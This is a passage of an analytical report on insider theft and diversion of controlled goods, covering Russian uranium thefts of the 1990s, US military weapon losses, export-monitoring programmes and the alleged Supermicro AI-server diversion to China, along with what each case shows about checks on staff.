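The plant never noticed the loss. On 9 October 1992 Smirnov was at Podolsk station, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he met neighbours whom police suspected of stealing batteries. Police detained the whole group, and Smirnov told the officers what was in his lead containers. According to the General Accounting Office's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* (2002), police instead arrested Smirnov because they suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. Either way, they were not looking for uranium. The court convicted him on 11 March 1993 of stealing and storing radioactive material. He could have received ten years in prison, according to Frontline's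 *Podolsk, Russia*, but the judge gave him three years' probation.

### Two thefts from the navy, 1993

The fuel store at Andreeva Guba, on the Kola Peninsula in northern Russia, had an alarm system that a guard monitored around the clock. On the night of 29 July 1993, the guard on duty, a sailor named Antonov, and another sailor, Popov, stole two fuel rods containing 1.8 kg of uranium enriched to 36 per cent. They hid the uranium in woods outside the base. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*, which relies on the military prosecutor who investigated, describes a cut alarm wire and a forced padlock.

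Security officers soon discovered the rods were missing and immediately suspected Antonov because he had been on duty. Both sailors confessed, and the authorities recovered the uranium shortly after the theft. In November 1995 a court sentenced Antonov to four years in prison and Popov to five. The sailors claimed two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted both officers for lack of proof.

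The alarm was weak because it alerted only one person. A second alarm post under a different command would have forced the thieves to recruit someone there too. The missing rods were easy to notice because they were whole objects, like the cans at Wilmington.

Four months later, on 27 November 1993, thieves took about 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent from a fuel store at the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reports that a naval officer walked out with it after his brother, a shipyard worker, told him the fuel was poorly guarded. The thieves kept the fuel in a garage for months because they had no buyer. In June 1994, according to Ewell, a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find one, and the co-worker told the authorities. The authorities arrested three people, two of them naval officers, as the General Accounting Office recorded.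 Two of the three received three and a half years in prison, and a court acquitted the third.

### Larger groups, and a dishonest director

Thefts at other plants involved more people but less dangerous materials. At Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons centre in the Urals, a storekeeper agreed with an engineer to steal 5.5 kg of unenriched uranium, according to Mytsykov. The storekeeper also took platinum, titanium and tantalum. Investigators could not compare his stock with the records, because no one had ever taken an inventory of the store.

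At the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, a former employee used his contacts to recruit middle-ranking staff. In December 1996, a Kazakh court sentenced a group of 18 over the theft of 146 kg of low-enriched uranium, 439 kg of thorium and other metals, and gave the leader eight years. Ewell, drawing on newspaper reports, reported that the stolen goods travelled to Russia by car and passenger bus. Requiring a second person at the workbench would have added little protection, since the recruiter was already approaching staff one after another.

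Mayak's isotope factory would have needed a different rule, because its director was the one breaking the rules. He ordered his staff to falsify customs papers for exports of iridium-192, a radioactive isotope with no use in nuclear weapons, to a company in Britain. The exports continued for at least two years. Then the factory sent one shipment through St Petersburg instead of the local customs post, and inspectors there noticed that its radiation did not match its papers. A court found the director guilty and gave him six years' probation. The prosecutor asked for a harsher sentence, but a higher court reduced the probation to four years.

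The local customs officers were independent of the factory but had less experience than the inspectors in St Petersburg. An outside check on a custodian needs people who can recognise a false declaration. Highly enriched uranium emits less radiation than many isotopes and is harder to detect, and Ewell saw no reason to think the local post would have stopped it either.

### The American-funded programme

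The largest foreign effort to protect these materials was the US Department of Energy's Material Protection, Control and Accounting programme. It grew out of Nunn-Lugar, the wider American scheme to secure Soviet weapons. Its annual budget rose from $11 million in 1994 to $137 million in 1998, by which time it covered 53 sites in eight countries. At some sites, vaults, alarms, detectors and video monitors replaced a rusty padlock on an old gate. The programme also paid for computerised accounts to replace the ledgers. Luch was among the sites that received extensive improvements.

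No confirmed theft of weapons-grade material appeared in the open literature between January 1995 and December 1997. Ewell considered whether the programme was responsible. She suggested that better protection and greater awareness of the danger could explain the lull, but she also gave less hopeful explanations. Governments may have concealed cases, smugglers may have become more skilful, and thieves may have hidden material before the new equipment arrived. Western intelligence services may also have lost interest in pursuing leads after a German sting operation caused a scandal by bringing plutonium to Munich on a passenger flight.

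Cases from 1998 onwards slightly weakened the hopeful reading. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, described a reported attempt by a group of workers in the Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Russia's security service announced in December 1998 that it had stopped them. Some Russian researchers suspect that the service's local branch made the story up to impress Moscow, and no report of a trial followed.

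The new equipment was best suited to stopping a lone thief. A detector at the gate would probably have caught Smirnov, and a computerised ledger makes it harder for one person to hide a loss in the calculations. The equipment would have done less to stop the director at Mayak, whose goods left openly with paperwork. A smaller American programme, which trained border and police officers, was more relevant to his kind of scheme, but it made little progress before 1997. The General Accounting Office concluded in 2002 that American efforts to help other countries combat nuclear smuggling needed stronger coordination and planning.

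At the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine, Russia stopped most of the joint security work with the United States. Protection at the northern naval sites was still incomplete. In 2019 a Murmansk court gave their operator, SevRAO, until December 2022 to install new barriers, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The company had asked for two more years. Andreeva Guba now has fences, sound buildings and measuring equipment, much of it from a clean-up that European countries supported. The Moscow Times' *How This Russian Nuclear Waste Dump Became an Unlikely Victim* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine has cut off that foreign funding.

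### The IAEA's guidance, step by step

The IAEA first published its guide to insider threats in 2008, as No. 8 in its Nuclear Security Series, and revised it in 2020 as No. 8-G (Rev. 1). Both versions are advisory. The guide's "should" statements record an international consensus on good practice, but each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and a plant must follow the advice only if its government writes it into law or a licence.

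The first step is to identify possible insiders. The state describes the threats it considers credible, and the operator then works out which jobs, including those with remote computer access, would let someone carry them out. A passive insider only supplies information, as the shipyard worker at Sevmorput did. An active insider opens doors, ignores alarms or steals, with or without violence. According to the guide, passive and non-violent insiders can be expected to stop if they are likely to be identified. Antonov is a counterexample, since anyone investigating a theft during his watch would start with him.

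The operator also identifies what an insider might take. The guide sorts nuclear material into three categories by how attractive it is and how much harm it could do, with stronger protection for the more dangerous categories. A thief can get round this by collecting small amounts from a weakly protected category until the total would belong in a better protected one. He may also hide the material inside the site and remove it all at once. He then passes the gate only once, so the calculation for Podolsk no longer applies.

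The next step is prevention, in which the operator vets staff, divides up their access, and withdraws it when they leave. *Insider Threat* (Edwards, Scott and Rodger, 2018), a paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, warns against relying too heavily on vetting and other rules-based measures. Smirnov's record supports this warning because, by his own account, he had never taken even a bolt from the plant before 1992.

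The remaining measures assume that prevention has failed. Detection means noticing the act, delay means slowing it down, and response means stopping it, or finding and recovering the material afterwards. Luch did not detect the theft, so it could not respond. Andreeva Guba had only a padlock to delay the theft, but it responded quickly. The guide recommends several layers, so that an insider who defeats one measure still faces another. It also recommends that operators evaluate the whole system, with separate evaluations for collusion and slow theft, because a plant that does well against a sudden theft by one person can do badly against these.

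### Why managers underrate insiders

Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They argue that organisational habits and ordinary biases lead managers to play down the danger. One such bias is the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like is trustworthy. Smirnov described a similar attitude at his own plant when he said, "who would suspect me?"

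Guards are another overlooked threat. A senior Russian nuclear security manager called them "the most dangerous internal adversaries", and in one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts. Hiring more guards therefore does not necessarily make a site safer. The percentage may not apply to nuclear plants, where the public record has too few cases to calculate one. But Antonov fits the pattern, and so does a former guard at the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania, who stole a 280 kg fuel assembly with others in 1992. A routine inventory revealed the loss in 1993, and he turned himself in four years later.

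Bunn and Sagan also cite an American study of 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980. The study attributed most of them to insiders. This is evidence about sabotage rather than theft, and someone who breaks a valve out of anger may have little in common with someone who steals fuel to sell.

### Thefts that nobody discovered

An American government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), attributes almost all known nuclear thefts to insiders. Sagan limits the claim to thefts whose circumstances are known, and says insiders committed or helped with all of them (Parker, 2014, *Stanford scholar says insider threats pose security risks at nuclear facilities*).

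Very few cases involving weapons-usable material have "known circumstances." Potter and Sokova listed 18 incidents involving the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2001. In 12, the source of the material was unknown or unconfirmed, so nobody outside government can say with confidence who removed it. Four of the other six involved an identifiable insider: Podolsk, the two naval thefts, and a 1994 theft from the Elektrostal fuel plant, where one of the three suspects was an employee. Under the claim, inside help also includes a worker merely mentioning that a store is badly guarded.

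Solved cases may overstate the insiders' share of thefts, because insider thefts have fewer possible suspects and so may be easier to solve. Suppose insiders and outsiders each commit ten thefts, and investigators establish the facts in six of the insider thefts but only one of the others. Insiders would then account for six of the seven known cases, or 86 per cent, though they committed only half the thefts.

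The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because an outsider usually has to break something to get in and staff notice the damage, whereas Smirnov's thefts left no trace. Hobbs and Moran (2015) point out in *Insider Threats* that insiders can bypass layers of security that an outsider would have to defeat, which is a good reason to expect insiders to commit most thefts. Sagan's claim is probably right about who steals, but the known cases are too few and too unrepresentative to give a percentage.

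The IAEA's incident database does not solve this problem, because it depends on what governments choose to report. As of 2002 it contained none of the three thefts described above. It listed a total of 8.73 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium stolen and recovered between 1993 and 2001, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40 kg. Potter and Sokova's list came to over 42 kg, but 18.5 kg of that was the uranium in the Chelyabinsk story, which they considered at most a failed attempt. More than a third of the IAEA's total came from a 3.05 kg seizure in St Petersburg that Russia reported in 1994. No account of a prosecution appeared, and some Russian analysts suspect that officials invented or altered the case.

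Other records also conflict. One Russian nuclear official spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material in 1999, and another spoke of at least 23 attempts a year later. Bellona (2002), an article from a Norwegian environmental group, describes a 1992 theft of 15 kg of highly enriched uranium in the Murmansk region. Potter and Sokova list no such theft, and Bellona's account may be a garbled version of one of the 1993 naval thefts.

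The best-documented thieves were mostly amateurs without a buyer. They were caught because they carried the uranium around, asked acquaintances for help, or offered it to undercover police. Staff who already had a buyer would not have needed to do any of this, particularly if their director could sign the export papers. No such group appears in the record, but one may have existed and gone undetected.

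## Arms and defence technology, 2001 to 2024: soldiers, contractors and compliance staff

A soldier can steal a rifle sight and list it on eBay the same evening, whereas the men who stole uranium in the 1990s had trouble finding buyers. The US military has an estimated 4.5 million firearms and a vast stock of parts, ammunition and equipment, and it often puts soldiers on their first tour of duty in charge of the storerooms.

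### Counting the missing firearms

In June 2021 the Associated Press (AP) reported that at least 1,900 US military firearms were lost or stolen during the 2010s. The Army and Air Force could not readily give a figure, so AP reporters built their own database. According to *Associated Press investigation finds military weapons vanish, appear on streets*, Florida Politics' reprint of the story, they used hundreds of criminal case files and property loss reports, internal military analysis and small-arms registries. Where they could, they excluded weapons lost in combat or in accidents such as aircraft crashes.

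The Navy reported 211 missing firearms and the Marines' data showed 204, so most of the AP's total came from the Army, which produced several different counts:

| Army source | Period | Missing firearms |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons registry, released in 2019 | Six years | 288 |
| Summaries of closed criminal cases | 2010–2019 | 230 |
| The same summaries | 2013–2019 | 62 |
| Internal memos | 2013–2019 | 1,303 |
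| Hand search of records, 2021 | 2010s | 469 |

An Army spokesman called the case summaries the most accurate list, but they left out open investigations and several major closed ones. The registry data also omitted 19 missing weapons that reporters identified by serial number, including a machine gun that a National Guard unit in Wyoming had reported missing in 2014. Charles Royal, who ran the registry, said his superiors blocked the release of a fuller answer he had prepared in 2012 (Army Times, *For years, US Army hid, downplayed extent of firearms loss*, 2021). The memos probably overstate the number of missing weapons, since the Army said they included some combat losses and recovered weapons, and perhaps some duplicates.

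The Army's hand search followed an order from General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that every service recheck its figures. The Army did not say which weapons it had excluded, and the AP could not verify the result. Hall and Pritchard (2021) reported in *Department of Defense reforms target U.S. military's missing weapons problem* that the Pentagon's new total for all services was about 1,540 from 2010 to summer 2021, against the AP's updated count of at least 2,000 for 2010 to 2020. The Army's revision removed more than 1,000 weapons from the AP's count, and the Marines cut their own figure to 31 by excluding weapons that went missing in combat zones. Yet the two totals differ by only about 460, so the Pentagon must have counted some 700 weapons that the AP had not, perhaps from the Air Force, which had refused to give the AP its data.

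Pentagon officials replied that they could account for more than 99.9 per cent of their firearms. They had 4.5 million in stock, so up to 4,500 could still be missing, which is more than anyone has counted.

Nobody knows what share of the missing weapons military personnel took. The Army's memos listed theft and neglect as the most common causes but did not give the number of insiders among the thieves. The nearest figure comes from 45 Navy and Marine investigations, in which investigators found no suspect in 55 per cent of cases. The other 45 per cent may include cases with outside suspects and cases in which the weapon turned up, so it does not measure the insiders' share. In the unsolved cases, investigators found stock counts that were weeks or months late and records that had been destroyed or falsified. These were failures by staff, but they could equally hide theft or carelessness.

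### Armourers, guards and a training unit

In some individual cases, the insiders are known. In 2011, military police officers stole 26 assault rifles from Fort Irwin in California and sold some to a street gang. At a Navy special boat unit in the same state, investigators looking for four missing trigger assemblies found that the armoury's inventory manager was altering electronic records to show items as moved or transferred. Federal prosecutors declined to file charges. The trigger assemblies could have made civilian rifles fully automatic, and a count of complete rifles would not have revealed the loss.

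Ammunition is even harder to account for, because the Army and Air Force expect it to be used up. Members of a small-arms training unit at Fairchild Air Force Base, in Washington state, discussed stealing thousands of rounds a day, according to court records described by The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military. They sometimes falsified records for colleagues who could not get to the range, then kept the unused rounds. One airman told an undercover investigator that everyone in the unit knew. Investigators discovered the thefts only because they were looking into a sergeant's social media posts about seizing the US Capitol. The sergeant received two years in prison.

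### Fort Campbell

In October 2016 a federal grand jury indicted six soldiers from Fort Campbell, an Army base in Kentucky, and two civilians, John Roberts and Cory Wilson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Fort Campbell Soldiers and Two Others Charged* reports the accusation that the soldiers stole more than $1 million worth of equipment and the civilians sold it on eBay, partly to buyers in Russia, China and other countries. The equipment included machine-gun parts, sniper telescopes, flight helmets and communications headsets. Army Times' *Fort Campbell soldiers sold stolen Army gear to buyers overseas* (2016) reported that some of it belonged to a class that the military must destroy and may never sell as surplus.

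Two of the soldiers, Jonathan Wolford and Dustin Nelson, were in charge of their company's arms supply room. Wolford testified at Roberts's trial that they began by selling spare parts that were not listed in the company's property books. They delivered about 70 boxes of parts and gear for $1,200, according to Military Times' *Federal trial details black market for military equipment* (2017). A stock count compares the shelves with the books, so it can't reveal the loss of parts that were never listed. A two-person rule wouldn't have helped either, because both people in charge of the room were selling.

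The surplus came from more than one source. Michael Barlow, a former platoon sergeant, testified that his company came home from Afghanistan with five large cargo containers of equipment as American bases there closed. WPLN's *Fort Campbell soldiers indicted for stealing classified gear* reports that some items apparently came from a unit the Army had recently disbanded. When a base closes or a unit disbands, its property needs a new custodian, and until someone inventories it again, the person who packed the container may be the only one who knows what is inside.

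Missing serial numbers made the thefts harder to prove. An Army investigator admitted in court that she often could not show that an item on eBay came from Fort Campbell, only that it resembled something reported stolen.

The seven other defendants pleaded guilty. In August 2017 a jury convicted Roberts of conspiracy, ten counts of wire fraud and two of violating the Arms Export Control Act. The court sentenced him to 15 years and ordered him to pay $4.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Sentenced In Fort Campbell Army Equipment Conspiracy*. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence. It rejected two of the increases that had lengthened his term, one based on a finding that the stolen equipment was worth more than $3.5 million (Justia's *United States v. Roberts* (2019)). Wilson, whose plea included an export charge,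 received 44 months.

The soldiers took the equipment out of Army custody and civilians exported it. None of the soldiers was convicted of an export offence. They pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal and sell Army property, and Barlow also pleaded guilty to theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Four Defendants Sentenced In Fort Campbell Army Equipment Theft And Conspiracy* (2018) and the earlier announcement record that Kyle Heade received 30 months in prison and the other five soldiers received probation, in one case with time already served.

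Roberts and Wilson looked for soldiers who were already selling gear through classified advertisements or Facebook, then asked them for rarer items. Wilson said many were young and short of money or needed it for drugs. The two buyers ran much less risk than a thief who has to sound out honest colleagues, because they could tell from the soldiers' own advertisements whom to approach.

### What Congress and the services changed

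In December 2021 Congress required the Pentagon to report each year on thefts, losses and recoveries of weapons. It also made the defence secretary responsible for entering confirmed thefts in the FBI's national crime database, which regulations had previously assigned to the services and their units. The Army replaced paper loss reports with a digital form, had a central office verify serious incidents, and let commanders see in real time what was missing. The Navy required units to notify a higher headquarters, and the Marines planned more inspections.

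Most of these changes make a loss harder to conceal once someone has noticed it. They do less to detect losses, apart from the Marines' inspections, and they would have missed Wolford's unlisted parts. A provision in the US Code, reproduced by GovInfo, had already required the defence secretary to keep a central computer system for thefts and losses of military supplies, so central records were not a new idea.

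Outsiders can't tell whether losses have fallen, because the Pentagon gave its annual reports a low-level classification that keeps them from the public. When The War Horse asked members of the armed services committees in 2024, none confirmed that they had read the reports. That May, 31 pistols had gone missing from Fort Moore in Georgia. Congress has since extended the reporting requirement to 2029, according to the copy of the US Code at CustomsMobile.

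### An administrator who screened his own sales

Jonathan Soong handled software licences, not physical stock, as an administrator at the Universities Space Research Association, a contractor that licensed Army-owned flight software for NASA. According to the Justice Department, he sold the licences, screened buyers against the export lists, issued the licences and, when necessary, sent the software abroad himself.

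One of the programs, CIFER, helps engineers analyse and design aircraft control systems. BIS had put Beihang University in Beijing on its Entity List for its part in developing military rockets and drones, so exporting specified US items to the university required a licence. In January 2023 Soong pleaded guilty to exporting the software to Beihang without one. He admitted knowing that he needed a licence and using an intermediary to conceal the real buyer. A judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison that April.

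Soong's employer had a screening procedure, but the only evidence that anyone had followed it came from Soong himself. Prosecutors said that when NASA asked about sales to China, he at first lied and fabricated evidence of his checks, and admitted the truth only when the company's lawyers questioned him further. A falsified screening record is harder to detect than a falsified stock record because it cannot be checked against the goods on the shelf, particularly when the product is software and the seller keeps the original.

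A second signature would have helped only if the second person had seen the correspondence, because someone who saw just the intermediary's name might have approved the sale in good faith. Prosecutors said Soong had also directed some licence payments to his own accounts, so a finance clerk with no knowledge of export law could have exposed him by comparing licences issued with payments received. That check would have missed an employee who made the same sale but left the payments alone.

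The association reported the matter to the government, and in 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute, citing the association's disclosure and cooperation. That is a fair result for a custodian deceived by its own employee. But NASA, the customer, asked the first awkward question, and a company that wanted the sale to go through could have answered with the same false records.

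### Checking arms after they leave

American law requires the government to monitor arms after export. One of the two main monitoring programmes, the State Department's Blue Lantern, covers weapons that companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Before the department approves a licence, embassy staff may confirm that the buyer exists and placed the order. After delivery, they may visit to see the goods. The department completes a few hundred checks a year against more than 20,000 licence applications. It picks cases that look suspicious, so the share of checks that find problems is not a reliable estimate of how common problems are among all exports. BIS makes similar visits for dual-use goods, including AI servers.

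The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms transferred from government to government. Most receive routine monitoring, which often means American officials look at them while visiting for another reason. Sensitive items such as shoulder-fired missiles and night-vision devices receive enhanced monitoring. Officials compare each item's serial number with the delivery records, normally once a year, and inspect the storage site's locks, fences, guards and access logs.

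The inspectors don't work for the army that holds the weapons, but they depend on it to let them in and to account for any weapons no longer there. They can't inspect a fired missile, so the recipient reports it as used. A dishonest officer could report a stolen missile the same way, which is the Fairchild problem with a more dangerous item.

The war in Ukraine strained this system badly. A January 2024 evaluation by the Defense Department's Inspector General found that by 2 June 2023 the United States had supplied Ukraine with about $1.7 billion worth of weapons that required enhanced monitoring. Serial-number inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion worth, or 59 per cent. The evaluators cited the speed and volume of deliveries, the small American staff in Kyiv and limits on their movement.

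An overdue inventory means that nobody checked or recorded the item in time. The weapon may be at the front, destroyed, in the right warehouse, or stolen. The Inspector General did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and said that this was outside the scope of the evaluation, so the 59 per cent is not a rate of theft. The remaining 41 per cent is not a representative sample either, because officials could most easily inspect weapons in depots far from the fighting, and theft would probably be easier near the front.

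In December 2022, the Pentagon changed its rules to reduce the backlog, allowing Ukrainian forces to scan serial numbers and report the results themselves. This was sensible in a war zone, where the alternative was often no inventory at all, but it meant that the forces holding the weapons were also checking them. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Ukraine: DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024) that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine, so weapons lost in transit would appear to have been lost by the Ukrainian army.

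An Inspector General's report from October 2022, released in redacted form the following year, described how members of a volunteer battalion stole 60 rifles and almost 1,000 rounds of ammunition, apparently to sell them. Ukraine's intelligence services broke up the scheme. American officials do not check the serial numbers of ordinary rifles like these every year, and the report did not establish that the stolen rifles were American.

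### Insider-threat programmes after 2011

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents, many of them classified. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with access to classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Under minimum standards issued in 2012, each agency had to appoint a senior official, monitor what users did on classified networks, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and combine information from its security, personnel and computer departments. Combining information matters because one department may know about an employee's debts and another about his downloads, and neither record looks alarming alone.

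In 2016 the Pentagon extended similar duties to contractors with security clearances. It has also replaced five-yearly reinvestigations with continuous evaluation, in which computers continually check criminal, financial and other records, so the security office can learn of an arrest within days. By late 2021 the department had enrolled all its cleared staff. This does much to fix the backlog that the Pentagon's commission found after the Walker case.

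Colleagues often notice more than a database can record. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some had deliberately failed to report all they knew. Supervisors had cautioned him but left his access in place. At Fairchild, colleagues had even less reason to report what they knew, because they shared the ammunition.

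These programmes exist mainly to protect classified information, and much export-controlled material is unclassified. Soong's case concerned unclassified software, and the headsets on eBay were equipment that soldiers used every day. An AI company or a server warehouse without classified contracts also falls outside the rules, even if it chooses to vet its staff.

### Does screening predict betrayal?

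Serious betrayal is rare, so even a good test flags many more honest people than traitors. The National Academies worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that the Department of Energy had requested. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a polygraph about as accurate as studies of specific incidents suggest. The examiners can choose how readily to fail people:

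| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

Under the strict setting, about one in 200 people who fail is a spy, and the agency must investigate or lose the 1,598 who are not. Under the lenient setting, most of the spies pass and may be trusted more afterwards. The committee expected real screening to do worse, because examiners ask about unspecified past or future misconduct instead of a known event. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

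Defenders of the polygraph say it also deters people and draws out confessions, and the committee accepted that it might, so long as employees believe it works. But those benefits don't show that it can tell a spy from an honest employee. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow. *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique*, a 2019 review by Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, found that the quality of research had changed little since the committee's report and that the committee's conclusions still held.

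Background checks can also flag far more honest people than thieves. Suppose a base has 4,000 soldiers, 400 of them in financial trouble, and those 400 include all six of the base's thieves. A debt check would flag all six, along with 394 honest soldiers. The base couldn't reasonably dismiss all 400, but it could offer them help with their finances and temporarily keep them out of the arms room.

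Newer work therefore pays more attention to how people change. Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015) describes a common sequence in past cases: a vulnerable person comes under stress, behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and meets a poor response from managers. Teixeira's case fits the last two steps well. However, the method starts from known offenders. Many employees go through a divorce and quarrel with a supervisor without stealing anything, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much the sequence raises the odds of an offence.

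Vetting is still useful because it can remove some plainly unsuitable people and catch debts or arrests early. Nothing in the evidence justifies letting a good result replace a check on the goods. Even if Soong's employer had screened him every month, it might have found nothing, but a colleague reviewing his sales would have had a customer list to check.

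## AI servers diverted to China, 2022 to 2026: what the cases show about staff

Jonathan Soong screened his own sales, so his colleagues had little chance of catching him. Companies that build AI servers divide this work among salespeople, compliance officers and auditors, but in the largest chip case so far, prosecutors say a company's co-founder and two associates got the servers past both the compliance officers and auditors.

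An AI server is a computer that data centres use to train and run AI models. It usually holds eight specialised processors called GPUs, weighs more than 100 kg, carries a serial number and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Staff can't hide one in a pocket or copy it with a photograph, as they could a key list, so it should be one of the easier controlled goods to account for.

### The controls and the size of the leak

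On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, the aim was to restrict China's access to computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work. A year later BIS extended the controls to slightly slower chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed to stay just under the original limits. In January 2026 it began considering licence applications for one restricted chip, the H200, case by case, but that does not make earlier unlicensed shipments lawful.

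Smuggled chips do not appear in trade statistics, so estimates of their number vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's processors had arrived there in three months.

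Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. By March 2026, a company spokesperson quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* was instead calling diversion "a losing proposition across the board", because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted machines. The lack of support may make a smuggled server less useful, but it does not show how many servers have been smuggled.

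### The sales to Company-1

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a server maker in San Jose, California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

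Liaw had left Super Micro once before, during an accounting investigation that the company settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2020 for $17.5 million. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he returned as an outside consultant in May 2021, then became a senior vice-president, and rejoined the board in December 2023. The Indian Express reported that prosecutors date the start of the scheme to about October 2023, roughly two months before he rejoined the board.

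The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how prosecutors think the sales worked. Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody had a licence to send them there. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the three men and Company-1's executives supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

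Company-1's server purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers were diverted to China in one burst between late April and mid-May 2025.

Neither figure says how many chips were involved, but a rough conversion is possible. If an eight-GPU server costs between $250,000 and $500,000, then $510 million buys between 1,020 and 2,040 servers, holding some 8,000 to 16,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for the whole of 2024 was 10,000. If the allegation is true, about three weeks of one scheme in 2025 moved roughly that many, which makes the bottom of their range look too low for 2025, though it proves nothing about 2024. (An FBI official, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a second version of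 the announcement, spoke of "hundreds of servers". That is hard to square with $510 million unless each server cost more than half a million dollars.)

In the thefts described earlier, the victims lost uranium, night-vision tubes or rifle parts. Super Micro sold the servers to a paying customer, so a count of its warehouses would have matched its books. The US attorney, Jay Clayton, said the aim was "to drive sales and generate revenues". An employee who steals stock has to hide the loss, but a salesman who diverts goods by selling them brings in money, so his managers have less reason to look closely.

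### What the compliance team noticed

Super Micro's compliance officers were suspicious of Company-1 and, as its purchases grew, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. In the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million and was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. Within a year, prosecutors allege, servers worth five times as much passed through Company-1 in about three weeks.

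Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. When staff asked about Company-1, the defendants used encrypted messaging apps to exchange draft answers with false information about its sales and operations. They also "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members" to authorise shipments, according to the indictment, as quoted by CRN. A compliance officer can refuse to clear a customer, but here that meant opposing a founder of the company who also sat on its board for most of this time.

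Prosecutors accuse Chang of helping to produce false leases for data-centre space, so one of the team's questions was evidently where Company-1 could be running so many machines. Each server draws 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load. At the same rough prices as before, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 10,000 of them, which would need roughly 70 to 100 megawatts before cooling. Few firms in Southeast Asia could have hidden a data centre that large or convincingly invented one. A lease is a weak substitute for seeing the data centre, particularly when the lease comes from the people selling the servers.

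The compliance team did not establish that the servers had gone to China, but it saw enough to stop deliveries, and the goods moved because the holds did not last. A comment quoted in Fortune (2026), that the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function", is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Better training in spotting warning signs would not have helped much to keep the holds in place. Compliance staff would have needed the power to maintain a hold against a senior executive's wishes, or someone outside his influence to whom they could take the dispute.

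### Who audited Company-1

Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. According to the indictment, as quoted by KEYT, Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers on display at one audit to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes this auditor as coming from within the company.

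This auditor is the closest thing in the case to a corrupt inspector, but prosecutors have not charged him. "Friendly" might mean that he knew about the diversion and helped, or only that he was known to be undemanding. Either way, he failed seriously by accepting hospitality from the firm he was auditing and relying on someone else's pictures, but neither is evidence that he knew the servers were fake.

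As with the two-person rule, the value of rotating auditors depends largely on who draws up the roster. If people on the sales side can influence which auditor is sent, they need to find only one who is unreliable, even if 99 in 100 are reliable. Rotation would not have helped unless somebody with no stake in the sale controlled it.

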